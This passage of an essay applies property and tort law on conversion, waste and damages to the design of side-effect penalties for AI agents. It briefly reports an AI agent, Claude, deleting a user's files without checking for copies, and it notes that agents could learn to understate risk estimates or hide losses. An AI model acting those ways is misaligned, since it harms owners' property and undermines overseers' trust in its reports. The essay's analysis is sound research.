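| Takes the hat to steal it, but puts it back on seeing a policeman | Yes | Intent | No |
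| Finds furniture in a house, stores it in the owner's name and tells the owner | No | | |
| Stores the furniture far away | Yes | The owner's inconvenience and expense | Yes: recovery is possible but costs much more |
| Stores it as in the first case, but it burns before the owner can fetch it | Yes | Harm to the chattel | Yes |
| Stores it in their own name, meaning to keep it | Yes | Intent | No |
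| Drives a car left with them for sale ten miles on their own business | No | | |
| Drives the car 2,000 miles | Yes | Extent of use | Partly: the car can go back, but the wear remains |
| Uses the car to carry drugs, and the government confiscates it | Yes | The owner's loss of control | Yes, for the owner |
| Drives the car meaning to keep it | Yes | Intent | No |

The owner permanently loses the thing in only three of the nine conversions. A rule that charged full value for irreversible losses and nothing for reversible ones would charge nothing in the other six.

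The hat kept for three months shows that duration alone can make a person liable for the full value of property that could still be returned. Similarly, a garage owner who deliberately takes half an hour to hand a driver the garage key has not converted the car inside, but one who takes a month has. The hat and the car are as easy to return after a long delay as after a short one, but their owners have gone without them for too long.

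Whether a side-effect penalty captures this depends on the baseline. Suppose the agent could return the hat in ten steps. With γ at 0.99 and the inaction baseline, the unreachability penalty is about 0.1 at every step that the hat is away, so it builds up like a hire charge. With the stepwise inaction baseline, which did best in the experiments, the agent is penalised for taking the hat but not for keeping it, because the hat would also stay where it is if the agent did nothing. Returning the hat would bring another small penalty, since that is also a change, so the agent has a slight reason to keep it.

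The two warehouses show why it matters who has to undo the move. Taking the furniture to the distant warehouse may be only slightly more work for the person with the van, but the owner then has to travel there and bring it all back. Under § 222A, the owner's effort counts. The reachability measures count the agent's own steps, so they would give an agent with a van nearly the same score for either warehouse.

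The thief puts the hat back on the rack before its owner has finished lunch. The hat isn't damaged, the owner never needed it in the meantime, and nobody has to do anything to put matters right. The thief still owes the hat's full value. A diner who took and returned it in the same way by mistake has not converted it, and at most might owe nominal damages, if a court counted so short a taking as dispossession. Comparing the world before and after could not distinguish the two diners. Newman and Smith's explanation is that a person who takes a thing in deliberate denial of the owner's rights has attacked the right itself, whatever happens to the thing.

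This makes the law harder to use for grading side effects, because a program may not have intentions in the relevant sense. But an agent often has a plan that its designers can inspect, and a plan to take the hat and keep it differs from a plan to take it and return it. Designers can see this difference before the agent touches the hat, when a penalty would be most useful.

### The gust of wind

Two diners each took someone else's hat by innocent mistake. The one who returned it at once owes nothing. The other had only reached the pavement when the wind blew the hat down a manhole, and owes the price of the hat even though the mistake was the same.

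Luck has the same effect elsewhere in § 222A. Half an hour's delay with the garage key becomes a conversion if a fire destroys the car during that half-hour. Driving a rented car ten miles beyond the agreed city is not a conversion unless a collision there seriously damages the car. In that case, the driver owes its full value even if the driver was not careless.

The drafters based the illustration of the hat and the manhole on an 1887 Rhode Island case, in which someone in good faith cut grass on another person's land and others carried it off, and on a Massachusetts court's 1927 remark about what would have happened if some property had been lost. They cited no case with the illustration's own facts. The fire illustrations have firmer support, because the drafters based them on decided cases from Minnesota in 1905 and Maine in 1912.

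The rule is easiest to justify from the owner's side. Once the hat is gone, either the owner or the taker must bear the loss, and the owner did nothing except hang it up. Newman and Smith add that people expose themselves to this liability only by choosing to take possession of something, and that they can't do so without notice of what it involves. This argument works well for the driver who drove a rented car too far, but less well for the diner, who knowingly took a hat without knowing it was someone else's.

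The philosopher Stephen Perry offers a better argument for the diner's case. According to Ripstein's summary in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* (2011), Perry holds that people are responsible for harm if they had an adequate capacity and opportunity to avoid causing it. The diner could have avoided the harm by looking inside the hat.

None of this shows that the unlucky diner behaved worse than the lucky one, and perhaps it doesn't need to. *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts the view that torts are wrongs one person does to another with the view that they are rules about liability for a remedy. If the hat rule only settles who should bear a loss, it can treat the two diners differently without blaming either.

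In the hat cases, a person owes full value if either the plan or the result was serious enough. The thief owes full value for planning to keep the hat, even though the policeman prevented it. If courts looked only at results, the thief would owe no more than the diner who returned the hat at once. The diner in the wind acted in good faith but still owes full value because the result was serious.

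Should an agent's penalty also depend on the outcome, or on the risk the agent took? A penalty is meant to change what the agent chooses and, unlike damages, compensates nobody.

On average, the two kinds of penalty can be equal. Suppose a hat is worth $100 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost each time someone takes it outside by mistake. A penalty based on outcomes is 100 for the one trip in a thousand that ends badly and 0 for the rest. A penalty based on risk is

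0.001 × 100 = 0.1

for every trip. An agent that knew the odds, and cared only about its average reward, would behave in the same way under both.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the odds from experience. Over 100 trips, it has about a 90% chance of never losing a hat (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), in which case it will have learned from the outcome-based penalty that taking hats carries no penalty. It would need roughly 100,000 trips to estimate the average penalty with a typical error of 10%, whereas the risk-based penalty gives the right figure on the first trip.

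Baude's files are another example of this. A penalty based on outcome would have been very small because Dropbox happened to have copies, while one based on risk would have been large because Claude apparently hadn't checked whether copies existed. Outcomes can also become known too late to use in training.

The case for basing penalties on outcomes is that basing them on risk requires someone to supply the one-in-a-thousand figure. A court doesn't need it, because by the time of the trial the hat is either on the rack or down the manhole. A designer who tries to estimate every risk in advance will overlook some. If the agent supplies the estimate and is penalized in proportion to it, training will reward the agent for estimating low. An outcome is harder to understate, though an agent penalized only for the losses people notice has a reason to hide them.

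Risk seems the better basis for an agent's decisions, as long as designers keep checking the risk estimates against actual outcomes. Overman and Bayati's method of raising the penalty's weight after something goes wrong is one way to use those outcomes, although it responds only after someone has suffered a loss. The rule in § 222A can still determine who pays the owner afterwards. The company or user behind the agent could owe the full price of the hat even if the agent took a very small risk.

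### Using without damaging

The effects-based factors in § 222A all measure setbacks to the owner. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein thinks that an account of property built on setbacks leaves out a whole class of wrongs. In *Private Wrongs* (2016), he separates wrongs of use, such as trespass and battery, from wrongs of damage, such as careless driving that injures someone. His starting point is that no person is in charge of another. My car is a means for pursuing my own purposes, so a neighbour who borrows it while I am asleep has used it for purposes I didn't choose. That wrongs me even if the neighbour refills the tank and I never find out.

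The American case that best fits this view is *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), which concerns land. A company had to deliver a mobile home, and the easiest route lay across a couple's snow-covered field. The couple refused permission, but the company hauled the home across anyway, without damaging the field. A jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer and deter others. The trial judge struck out the $100,000, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restored it.

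A penalty based on harm would be zero for that crossing. Ripstein's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains nominal damages as recognising that a wrong occurred, which fits the $1 award. The $100,000 is harder to use as evidence about property in general, because it punished the company for crossing after it had asked permission and been refused. A driver who wandered onto the field by mistake would have committed the same trespass but almost certainly faced no punitive damages. Ripstein also points out that courts outside the United States very rarely award punitive damages, and that their place in tort law is controversial.

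Chattel law provides the obvious reply to Ripstein. Suppose the driver had sat on the couple's parked tractor for five minutes after they had told him not to. He would have used their property without permission, but they would have no claim under § 218, because he neither took the tractor from them nor harmed it. If unauthorised use were a legal wrong in itself, they should be entitled to at least a dollar in nominal damages.

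One answer is that the lack of a claim for damages does not amount to permission. Under the Institute's comments on § 218, a possessor may use reasonable force to protect a chattel even from harmless interference, so the couple could have made the driver get down. Newman and Smith similarly describe the everyday duty as a simple rule against taking control of other people's things or meddling with them. On this reading, the driver breaks the rule even though the couple cannot sue for damages.

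Other parts of chattel law support Ripstein's view. An owner who is dispossessed has a claim without proving damage, and a thief must pay the full value of a hat even if it is undamaged. American law therefore follows the harm-based view for brief, harmless meddling, and something closer to Ripstein's view for taking control. This split is consistent with Hershovitz (2017), who argues in *The Search for a Grand Unified Theory of Tort Law* that Ripstein's single idea can't account for all the doctrine and that nobody should expect a simple explanation of such a complicated institution.

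Ripstein and Gardner disagree more deeply about why an owner's refusal counts at all. Ripstein holds that an owner's decision about their property binds other people "simply because of your say-so", and that there is no separate fact about what others ought to do with it. Gardner replies in *Ripstein on Private Authority* that this kind of authority still needs a justification. One justification Gardner offers is that a system that lets owners decide, even unwisely, may lead people to make better use of things overall than other systems would. Such a system needs limits to keep it under control.

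If Gardner is right, § 218 could be one of those limits, since lawsuits over every touched tractor would cost more than they were worth. An agent could reasonably have the same tolerance and move a stranger's coat off a chair to reach a socket without treating this as a small theft. If Ripstein is right, the agent needs another justification, such as that people who leave coats on chairs in shared rooms accept that others will move them. The two views differ most when the coat's owner has said "don't touch that". On Ripstein's view, the agent must then leave the coat where it is, whereas a penalty based only on harm would be the same whether or not the owner had objected.

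### The next Restatement

The American Law Institute is preparing a Restatement (Fourth) of Property, which will include new provisions on trespass to chattels and conversion. When Newman and Smith wrote their article, the drafters were revising a draft of the conversion sections for the Institute's governing Council.

The members had still not approved any conversion provisions by late 2026. In January the Council approved a property draft on a form of joint ownership by married couples and parts of mortgage law, according to The ALI Adviser's *January 2026 Council Meeting Update* (2026). In May the members approved a draft on concurrent ownership, leases and mortgages, according to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). They also approved the last sections of a separate Restatement on tort remedies. A draft becomes the Institute's current position only when the members approve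 it at an annual meeting, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Fourth, Property*. Section 222A will therefore remain the Institute's current position until at least 2027.

The draft wording that Newman and Smith quote would make someone liable for intentionally exercising "such control over the item as to deny another's superior title". The drafters were also trying to define conversion without mentioning the forced sale, which would remove the near-circularity of § 222A. Newman and Smith explain that someone who takes possession of a thing without authority commits conversion only if they deliberately deny the owner's rights, or cause the thing's loss or an alteration that destroys the owner's interest in using it.

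The thief fits the first route and the gust of wind fits the second. Neither route clearly covers the diner who innocently keeps a hat for three months and then returns it, or the person who stores furniture in a distant warehouse under its owner's name. If the final text follows that explanation closely, duration and inconvenience may count for less than they do now, and some people who take property in good faith and keep it for a long time would pay only for the loss they caused.

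## Altering and destroying

In the illustrations to § 222A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who deliberately shoots and kills someone else's horse has converted it and owes its full value, but there is no conversion if the horse is only scratched and soon recovers. Similarly, a person entrusted with a fur coat does not convert it by mending a hole in the lining without the owner's knowledge, but must pay for the whole coat if they cut it down so that the owner can no longer wear it.

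The dead horse is an easy case, because nobody can revive it and little that its owner valued is left. The coat is harder. It is still a fur coat in good condition, a smaller person could wear it for years, and it might sell for nearly as much as before. A general test for destruction could be the loss of a thing's physical form, its identity, or its usefulness to its owner. The keeper has only altered the coat by the first two tests but has destroyed it by the third, which is the only one that explains why the owner can claim the full price.

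The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz (2004), in *The Right To Destroy*, considers several definitions of destruction and finds none perfect. If destroying a thing means removing all its value, then knocking down a historic castle doesn't count as long as somebody builds with the rubble. If it means removing most of the value, then creasing a valuable baseball card counts, though most people would call that damage. Strahilevitz settles on a definition under which an owner destroys a durable thing by eliminating the value of every future interest in it, which roughly means leaving nothing worth having for the next owner. This suits an article about people who destroy their own property, but it would not cover the coat, which would still be good for a smaller next owner. When someone other than the owner cuts a thing, the present owner's use of it has to count too.

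### Wine, bronze and barrel hoops

Roman jurists argued for generations about who owns a new thing made by altering another person's material. The Sabinian school gave it to the owner of the material, and the Proculian school gave it to the maker. The *Institutes*, a textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century with the force of law, adopted an "intermediate opinion" (*Justinian's Institutes*, trans. Scott, 1932). Under this rule, the new thing belongs to the owner of the material if it can be turned back into that material, and otherwise to the maker. Someone who casts a cup from another person's bronze therefore has to give up the cup, because it can be melted down again, but someone who presses another person's grapes owns the wine.

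The reasoning seems to depend on whether the owner's property still exists. All of the bronze is still there in the shape of a cup, so its owner can claim it. The grapes no longer exist, so their owner has nothing to claim, and the wine has only ever belonged to the person who made it.

But this means a taker who changes the material permanently keeps the product, while one who changes it reversibly has to hand it over. Someone who has taken a neighbour's grapes therefore has a reason to press them before the neighbour asks for them back. Penalties on AI agents for irreversible effects create the opposite incentive.

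This is less odd than it looks, because the maker didn't get the wine for free. The next passage of the *Institutes* deals with purple thread that someone has woven into a garment. Because the change was permanent, the thread's owner could not reclaim it, but could sue a thief both for the theft and for the thread's value.

Roman law also left some reversible changes in place. If a man built another person's beam into his own house, the beam's owner could not make him take it out, but could claim double its value. The purpose was to avoid pulling down buildings. If the house later came down for some other reason, the beam's owner could claim the beam itself, unless he had already collected the double payment. An AI agent that undid every unauthorised change as soon as it discovered one could similarly destroy something worth more than what it restored.

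American courts inherited the problem of the new thing but came to rely on a different test. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), George Wetherbee had bought the right to cut timber on a piece of land from a man named Sumner. A summary of the title from local land agents listed Sumner as one of the land's two owners, but he had already sold his share. Wetherbee turned the timber, which he said was worth $25 standing, into barrel hoops worth nearly $700, and the landowners sued to get the hoops.

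The trial judge refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence about his good faith and the value of the timber, and the landowners won. The higher court ordered a new trial. If Wetherbee could prove that he had honestly believed he had permission, he could keep the hoops and would owe damages for the timber.

Justice Cooley reasoned that giving the landowners the hoops would cost an honest man 20 or 30 times the value of what he took, and give them a similar windfall. Cooley also thought that physical tests led to absurd results. A piece of wood might be easy to recognise in a church organ, but nobody would award the organ to the wood's former owner. Turning another person's corn into malt may only double its value, yet the law let the maker keep the malt. Cooley wrote that the rule aimed to treat both sides fairly, "not to establish any arbitrary distinctions, based upon mere physical reasons". For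 that purpose, the relative value of the labour and the materials mattered more than any chemical change.

Justinian's and Cooley's tests conflict when someone makes a valuable object out of recoverable material. Suppose a sculptor mistakes $25 worth of someone else's bronze for her own and casts a statue worth $700. Under Justinian's test, the owner of the bronze gets the statue because it could be melted back into bronze. Under Cooley's, the sculptor probably keeps the statue and pays $25. Cooley's answer seems better, since nobody is going to melt the statue.

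That answer depends on the sculptor's honesty. Cooley noted that the civil law, which descends from Roman law, let a maker keep the product only if the maker hadn't known who owned the materials. The sentence in the *Institutes* doesn't mention this condition. A New York court had applied the condition strictly to a man who knowingly made whisky from someone else's corn, and gave the whisky to the corn's owner. Cooley left open what Michigan would do in such a case.

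Honesty is not enough either if the change is small. Lexplug's *Isle Royale Mining Co. v. Hertin* summarises a later Michigan case in which some people cut another owner's trees by mistake and the owner then took the wood. Cooley held that the owner owed them nothing for their labour.

The value of the hoops helped Wetherbee only if his mistake was honest, and even then he owed damages, so *Wetherbee* does not show that creating enough value cancels out a taking. An agent that knows the timber belongs to someone else and cuts it because hoops sell well is in the same position as the whisky maker.

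### Improving what someone else will get back

Wetherbee had no right to the timber, but often the person who alters a thing holds it lawfully for a limited time. The law of waste limits what a temporary holder of land may do to it, for the benefit of whoever has it next. In a typical case, a will leaves a house to a widow for her life and then to the children. If the widow pulls the house down, or lets it fall into ruin, she commits waste. The disputed cases concern ameliorative waste, a lasting change that raises the property's market value.

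Wisconsin's Supreme Court set out the traditional rule in *Melms v. Pabst Brewing Co.* (1899). A tenant who materially changed the nature of a building committed waste, even if the change made the property more valuable. In an earlier case, the same court had stopped a tenant who rented a single room from year to year from building a chimney against the landlord's wishes. The court explained that a landlord who has fitted out premises for a certain use is entitled to get them back still fit for that use, and may refuse a different property even if it would sell for more.

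The court in *Melms* itself decided the other way. The Pabst brewing company tore down a mansion and lowered the ground to street level to make the plot suitable for business. Villemez's *Misconstruing Melms* explains that Pabst wrongly believed it owned the land outright, when it had bought only the widow's interest, which would end when she died. Her children, who were to receive the land after her death, sued. By the time Pabst tore the mansion down, it stood alone among factories and railway tracks and could no longer be rented for enough to cover the taxes and insurance.

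The court held that Pabst had not committed waste, but on narrow grounds. The surroundings had changed completely and permanently, through no act of Pabst's, and the change had made the house useless. No contract required Pabst to return the property in its old condition. Justice Winslow added that the decision did not entitle tenants to make substantial changes for their own convenience just because they could show some benefit.

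Thirty years later, in *Brokaw v. Fairchild*, the holder of a life interest in a mansion facing Central Park wanted to replace it with an apartment building. Nobody would rent the mansion, and he was losing money on it. The New York court refused to allow it because other private houses still stood nearby, so the surroundings had not changed completely. It also held that the people next in line for the house didn't have to justify wanting it. Law professors condemned the decision as rigid, and the state legislature overturned it.

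Villemez reports that most American courts now accept any change that raises the property's market value, although ten states still treat every material alteration as waste. Villemez thinks the majority has misread *Melms*, and Winslow's warning supports this view. The modern rule may still be a good one, since it spares people from maintaining useless buildings, but it does so by ignoring the wishes of anyone who values the old building for its own sake. In a 1994 Ohio dispute, a widow wanted to knock down a decaying barn, and a daughter who would later own part of the land wanted to keep it. An appraiser could show that the land was worth more without the barn, but couldn't measure how much the barn mattered to the daughter.

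An AI agent working on something it was lent is usually more like the tenant of the single room than like Pabst. It has the loan for minutes or hours, for a particular purpose, and the surroundings rarely change completely in that time. Suppose a user asks an agent to enter last month's sales in a colleague's spreadsheet, and the agent merges its six inconsistent sheets into one tidy table. Most people might prefer the new version, but the colleague knew where everything was in the old one, and another department's report may have drawn on one of the missing sheets.

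The traditional rule seems better for this agent than the market-value rule. The agent often can't see why the owner arranged things as they did, so its estimate of the improvement is unreliable. The argument for letting Pabst demolish the house was that leaving it alone would have wasted the land for years. Leaving a messy spreadsheet alone for an afternoon does very little harm. The agent could also make a tidy copy and leave the original as it was, which isn't possible with land.

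The mended coat suggests that an owner has little to complain about when someone makes a small repair. But even if the law would not force the mender to buy the coat, the mender may still have needed permission, and an owner who wanted to show the hole to an insurer would have a reason to object.

### Three ways to price a felled tree

When someone damages property without the owner's permission, a court may have to value the loss. It can use the cost of repair, the fall in market value, or the property's value to its owner. The first two are often close for a scratched car, because a buyer will deduct roughly what the repair would cost, but they can differ by a factor of a hundred for trees.

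In *Gilbert Wheeler, Inc. v. Enbridge Pipelines (East Texas), L.P.* (2014), the Wheeler family owned 153 acres of Texas woodland that they used as a retreat. They let Enbridge run a pipeline across it on condition that the company bored underground and spared the trees. Enbridge didn't pass this condition on to its contractor, who cut down several hundred feet of trees, bulldozed the ground and straightened a stream. The evidence and the jury's findings gave these figures:

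| What someone measured | Whose figure | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market value of all 153 acres before the damage | The trial record | $383,000 |
| Fall in market value | The Wheelers' expert | $0 |
| Fall in market value | Enbridge's expert | $3,000 |
| Reasonable cost of restoring the land | The jury | $300,000 |
| Cost of restoring the land | The Wheelers' experts | $585,745 to $857,589 |
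| "Intrinsic" value of the trees | The jury | $288,000 |

Texas courts normally award the cost of restoration if damage to land is temporary, and the fall in market value if it is permanent. Damage is temporary if someone can repair it and it isn't expected to keep recurring. The damage to the Wheelers' land met that definition, because their experts had shown that restoration was possible. But courts treat damage as permanent when repairs would cost far more than the land has lost in value, and the court did so here.

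That would have left the family with $3,000 at most, but Texas has another exception for trees. If felling them has hardly changed the land's market value, the owner can recover their intrinsic value, meaning their worth as ornament and shade. Earlier cases had allowed this only where the land had lost no market value, which probably explains why the family's own expert put the loss at zero. The Texas Supreme Court extended the exception to trivial losses, held that it covered the Wheelers' trees, and sent the remaining disputes back to a lower court.

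Whether damage was "temporary" or "permanent" depended little on how much of the property survived. In an earlier Texas case, a fire completely destroyed a company's facility, but the court treated the damage as temporary because the company could rebuild. Clearing the woodland counted as permanent damage because replanting cost too much. This supports treating cost as part of what makes a change reversible. An agent that considered only whether someone could replant the trees would have called the damage reversible.

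The court made these exceptions to avoid awarding owners too much or too little. An owner who received $300,000 for restoration could keep the money and leave the ground bare. That worry is sensible in general, but less so for a family who had made saving the trees a condition of the deal. For an agent choosing a route for the pipeline, the fall in market value is the worst of the three measures. If boring underground cost $50,000 more than clearing the surface, an agent that used this measure and valued the trees at $3,000 would cut them down.

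### Things with no market

Trees have a price at a nursery, but home films have no market price. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (Washington Supreme Court, 1979), a couple lost 32 reels of home film, which began with their wedding and honeymoon and included relatives who had since died. Mrs. Mieske had taken the reels to a shop to have them joined into four longer ones, and told the manager, "Don't lose these. They are my life." The shop sent them to a processing company, where they disappeared overnight, probably thrown out with the rubbish. The court upheld a jury award of $7,500.

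Washington's courts measure the loss of destroyed belongings by their market value. If they had none, the measure is the cost of replacing or reproducing them, and if that is impossible, it is their value to the owner. The shop and the processor argued that they owed only the cost of replacement film. The court answered that the couple had lost pictures of their lives, and that 32 rolls of blank film would hardly replace them. A penalty for side effects would be wrong in the same way if it let an agent replace burnt letters with an equal weight of printer paper.

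The court also said that owners could not recover for "sentimental" value, although a honeymoon film seems to have little other value to a couple. It avoided this problem by defining the word narrowly, to mean only excessive or affected emotion. If the word covered all feeling, the judges observed, nobody could recover for the wrongful death of a spouse or child. The jury therefore had to decide what the films were worth to the Mieskes without counting any unusual attachment, and the trial judge told the jurors that the law gave them no fixed standard for doing so. Their award of about $234 a reel shows only what one jury thought reasonable. The court itself said that an owner in this position "simply cannot be made whole".

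Other courts have been less willing to compensate owners for sentimental value. In *Landers v. Municipality of Anchorage* (1996), Alaska's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that excluded evidence of the sentimental and emotional value of lost family photographs and videotapes, but it ordered a new trial on what they were worth by another standard. The Texas court that recognised the intrinsic value of trees had held a year earlier that the owners of a dog, lost through someone's negligence, could recover only its economic value. It distinguished trees from dogs by saying that a tree's shade and ornamental value don't depend on the owner's emotions. An owner in Texas may therefore recover far more for a shade tree than for a dog with little market value, even if losing the dog caused more grief.

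This refusal has practical reasons. An owner can easily exaggerate a feeling after the loss, and a defendant has almost no way to disprove it. But these difficulties of proof don't show that the loss was small.

An agent could still usefully follow the order in which Washington's courts ask their questions. It can often find out for itself whether a thing is on sale, or whether someone could make another. If neither is true, the value depends on the owner, and the agent can't look it up.

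### When the owner wants the thing destroyed

So far, the damage has been done without the owner's permission. Owners also destroy their own things, and usually nobody objects when they throw out old clothes or unsent letters. Roman law recognised a right to use up or destroy one's property. Strahilevitz points out that the standard American law dictionary described an owner as someone who could do as they pleased with a thing, "even to spoil or destroy it", until the 1999 edition dropped the phrase.

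The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought arson more harmful to the public than simple theft, because a stolen thing still exists for someone to use and a burnt one doesn't. But he also thought that burning down one's own house was no felony if the fire did no harm to anyone else's, though in a town it was still a lesser crime.

Two recent critics would limit an owner's right to destroy property. Joseph Sax argues that someone who buys an important painting is its steward, and should have to preserve it and let scholars and the public see it. He would forbid owners to destroy things such as art, antiquities and some letters, but would exempt the artist or writer who created the work. Edward McCaffery goes further and argues that owners in a modern economy should have no right to waste their property.

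Strahilevitz defends the right to destroy one's own property, with some limits. People may write more frankly and take more risks in their work if they know they can destroy the results. Some owners destroy a thing to make a point, and Strahilevitz thinks the value of that expression can sometimes outweigh the waste. For example, a Chicago restaurant chain paid $113,824 for a baseball that fans blamed for their team's defeat, and then destroyed it. A rule that required owners to preserve everything of possible cultural interest would also be very expensive to administer.

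American courts have been most hostile to destruction when a will orders it. If a will tells the executor to demolish the owner's house, a court will probably prevent it. The usual argument is that the dead have nothing to lose, so the self-interest that restrains living owners is missing. Strahilevitz replies that the owner bears the loss while she is alive, because she could sell the right to take over the house at her death. If a buyer offers $200,000 for that right today and she refuses, she gives up $200,000 to have the house demolished. Strahilevitz proposes that courts carry out the instruction if the owner offered the future right for sale and turned down the price.

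This is a good test of whether the owner really wants the property destroyed, but a weaker one of whether destroying it does more good than harm, because the offer reflects what buyers would pay and not what neighbours or historians would lose. It would also reveal little about a box of family letters, which might attract no bidders.

A living owner's instruction is normally enough for an agent to alter or destroy something replaceable. If the thing is unique, following the instruction still doesn't wrong that owner, and American property law mostly leaves the choice to them, with exceptions for some historic buildings and works of art. Sax would say that the public also has a claim, which is more persuasive for a Rembrandt than for a diary. A more ordinary reason for care is that nobody can correct a mistake about what the owner meant or who the owner is. Suppose Mrs. Mieske had told an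 assistant to throw away the 32 reels. Her instruction alone would not have been enough, because the reels also belonged to her husband and contained pictures of his dead brother. Strahilevitz's defence of the right to destroy covers only a sole owner.

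## Copying, locking and deleting data

The Mieskes' films were irreplaceable because there was only one set of reels. If a cousin had owned scans of them, the family would have lost very little when the shop threw the reels out. The loss of a physical object rarely depends on whether copies exist elsewhere. Someone who takes a bicycle knows that its owner no longer has it. But copying a file leaves the owner with the original, and when a file is deleted, the owner may lose nothing or a year's work, depending on what other copies exist.

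### A file and its instances

Newman and Smith distinguish a *file*, a particular body of information, from an *instance*, a physical thing that stores it. A novel is a file, and a paperback and an e-book are both instances of it. Owners usually don't care which instance they use, as long as they can get at it when they want to and trust it to be accurate. Newman and Smith therefore suggest that if anyone can "possess" a file at all, they possess it while they have ready access to at least one instance.

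On this view, destroying an instance deprives the owner of the file only if the owner has no other instance. Whoever destroys it often can't tell whether others exist because, as Newman and Smith point out, examining an instance doesn't show whether it is one of many backups or the last record of data that nobody could collect again.

This weakens the case for strict liability, under which people pay even if they were not at fault. The diner who innocently took the wrong hat had to pay for it when the wind blew it away, but anyone holding a hat can see that nobody else has it. Someone who wipes the disk of a second-hand laptop can't see whether the files on it exist anywhere else. Newman and Smith argue that property law can bind strangers only because they can work out their duties from facts they can easily observe, but the relevant facts about a file are mostly hidden.

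They therefore want conversion of data to require knowing and intentional interference with someone's access to it. They suggest that courts might limit conversion further, to people who deny the owner all access, "as by deleting what one knows is the only copy". They offer this as a possible extension of the law, to be made cautiously if at all.

### Copying

American courts mostly agree that copying alone is not conversion. Newman and Smith contrast two decisions from 2005. An Arizona court found no conversion where someone copied a customer list and left the original in place, but a New York court found conversion where someone copied a file that existed nowhere else and then deleted the original. The New York case, *Shmueli v Corcoran Group*, concerned an estate agent who kept records of 14 years of deals on a computer the agency provided.

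Courts have disagreed about whether copying can be a property tort when the owner keeps the original. In 1977 a California court treated the sale of bootleg recordings as conversion, although the owner still had the music. In 2022 another California court held that unauthorised copying of electronic files was not a property tort. A New York trial court that had to decide whether conversion requires interference with the owner's access called the question "arguably unsettled", according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

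The best reason for keeping copying out of conversion is that copyright law already covers copying and limits the protection it gives. For example, copyright in a reference book doesn't stop anyone from copying the facts in it. If every unauthorised copy were also a conversion, the book's owner could use property law to get round that limit.

An agent that copies a file also uses the computer that holds it, and the computer is an ordinary chattel, or item of movable property. The leading case on using a computer without harming it is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over 21 months, Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company, each to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. He did not breach any security barriers, and he removed people from his list if they asked. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, and the lower courts ordered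 him to stop.

The state's highest court disagreed. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers, slowed them or kept Intel from using them. Intel's staff had spent time reading and trying to block the messages, but the court said this did not injure the computers, just as an unpleasant letter does not injure the recipient's mailbox. It applied the rule in § 218, under which a stranger who sits on a parked motorcycle and leaves no mark owes nothing.

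The court in *Hamidi* distinguished earlier cases in which the use had strained computers. In those cases, bulk advertising emails took up so much storage and processing power that internet providers had trouble serving their customers. *Trespass to Chattels*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes a harder case from 2000. Bidder's Edge was sending eBay's computers 80,000 to 100,000 automated requests a day to collect auction listings. A federal court ruled for eBay because the requests used some of its computers' capacity, though eBay probably could not have shown substantial interference. The *Hamidi* court explained this ruling partly by the harm that would follow if others did the same.

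That explanation matters for AI agents because many copies of an agent may run at once. Suppose a small website can answer 100,000 requests a day and each agent makes ten. One agent uses 0.01% of the site's capacity, which is too little to be worth penalizing, but 10,000 agents use all of it. Each agent's penalty would have to depend on what the others are doing, which a single agent usually can't see but the company that runs them can.

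### Locking

Someone can also deprive an owner of a file without copying or deleting anything. Louis Thyroff became an insurance agent for Nationwide in 1988 and worked on computers leased from the company. He also stored personal information, emails and records about his own customers on them, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Nationwide ended the agreement in 2000 and took back the computers with his files on them. Thyroff sued for conversion of the data.

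Nationwide was entitled to the computers, so the case depended on whether the data could support a separate claim. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, was unsure whether New York recognised a claim for conversion of electronic data, so it asked the state's highest court. The Second Circuit's *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co* (2007) records that the state court answered yes in March 2007, at least for electronic records that were "indistinguishable from printed documents".

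Under the older rule, a person could convert an intangible right only if a document embodied it, as a share certificate embodies a share. According to the law firm Dorsey (2007), the New York court abandoned that rule because a document is worth as much on a hard drive as in a filing cabinet, and because the tort had to be adapted to the widespread use of computers.

Newman and Smith describe what would happen without a rule like this. An employer who dismisses someone has to let them collect their belongings from the office. But if people have no rights in files themselves, the employer could take back a laptop and erase the family photographs on it without letting the employee copy them first, even though allowing this would be almost no burden to the employer.

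An AI agent can lock people out by changing a password, tightening a folder's permissions or cancelling an account. As with the bicycle locked in the garage, the agent can often reverse the change but the person locked out can't, and they may need access the same afternoon. The illustrations about the garage key suggest that a court would care how long the lockout lasted.

In *Kremen v. Cohen* (Kozinski, 2003), a federal appeals court applied California law to a dispute over an internet address, which only one person at a time can control. Gary Kremen registered sex.com in 1994. Stephen Cohen then sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter in which Kremen's company appeared to give up the address. Network Solutions transferred it to Cohen without trying to contact Kremen, and later told Kremen that it was too late to undo the transfer.

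A court ordered Cohen to return the address and pay $65 million, but he moved money abroad and disappeared. Kremen therefore sued Network Solutions for conversion. The trial court dismissed the claim because an internet address is intangible. The appeals court reinstated it, finding that California law required at most some connection between an intangible thing and a document, and that the electronic database of addresses counted as a document.

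Newman and Smith regard internet addresses as a fairly easy case for conversion. Unlike an ordinary file, an address has a single registry entry that anyone can check to see who holds it, and changing that entry shuts the previous holder out.

The same difference limits a recent change in English law. In 2007, in *OBG v. Allan*, Britain's highest court declined to extend conversion beyond tangible things. English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by suing. Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing is not barred from being property merely because it fits neither category. The barrister Yang (2025) notes in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that this is the Act's only substantive provision and that it came into force on 2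 December 2025.

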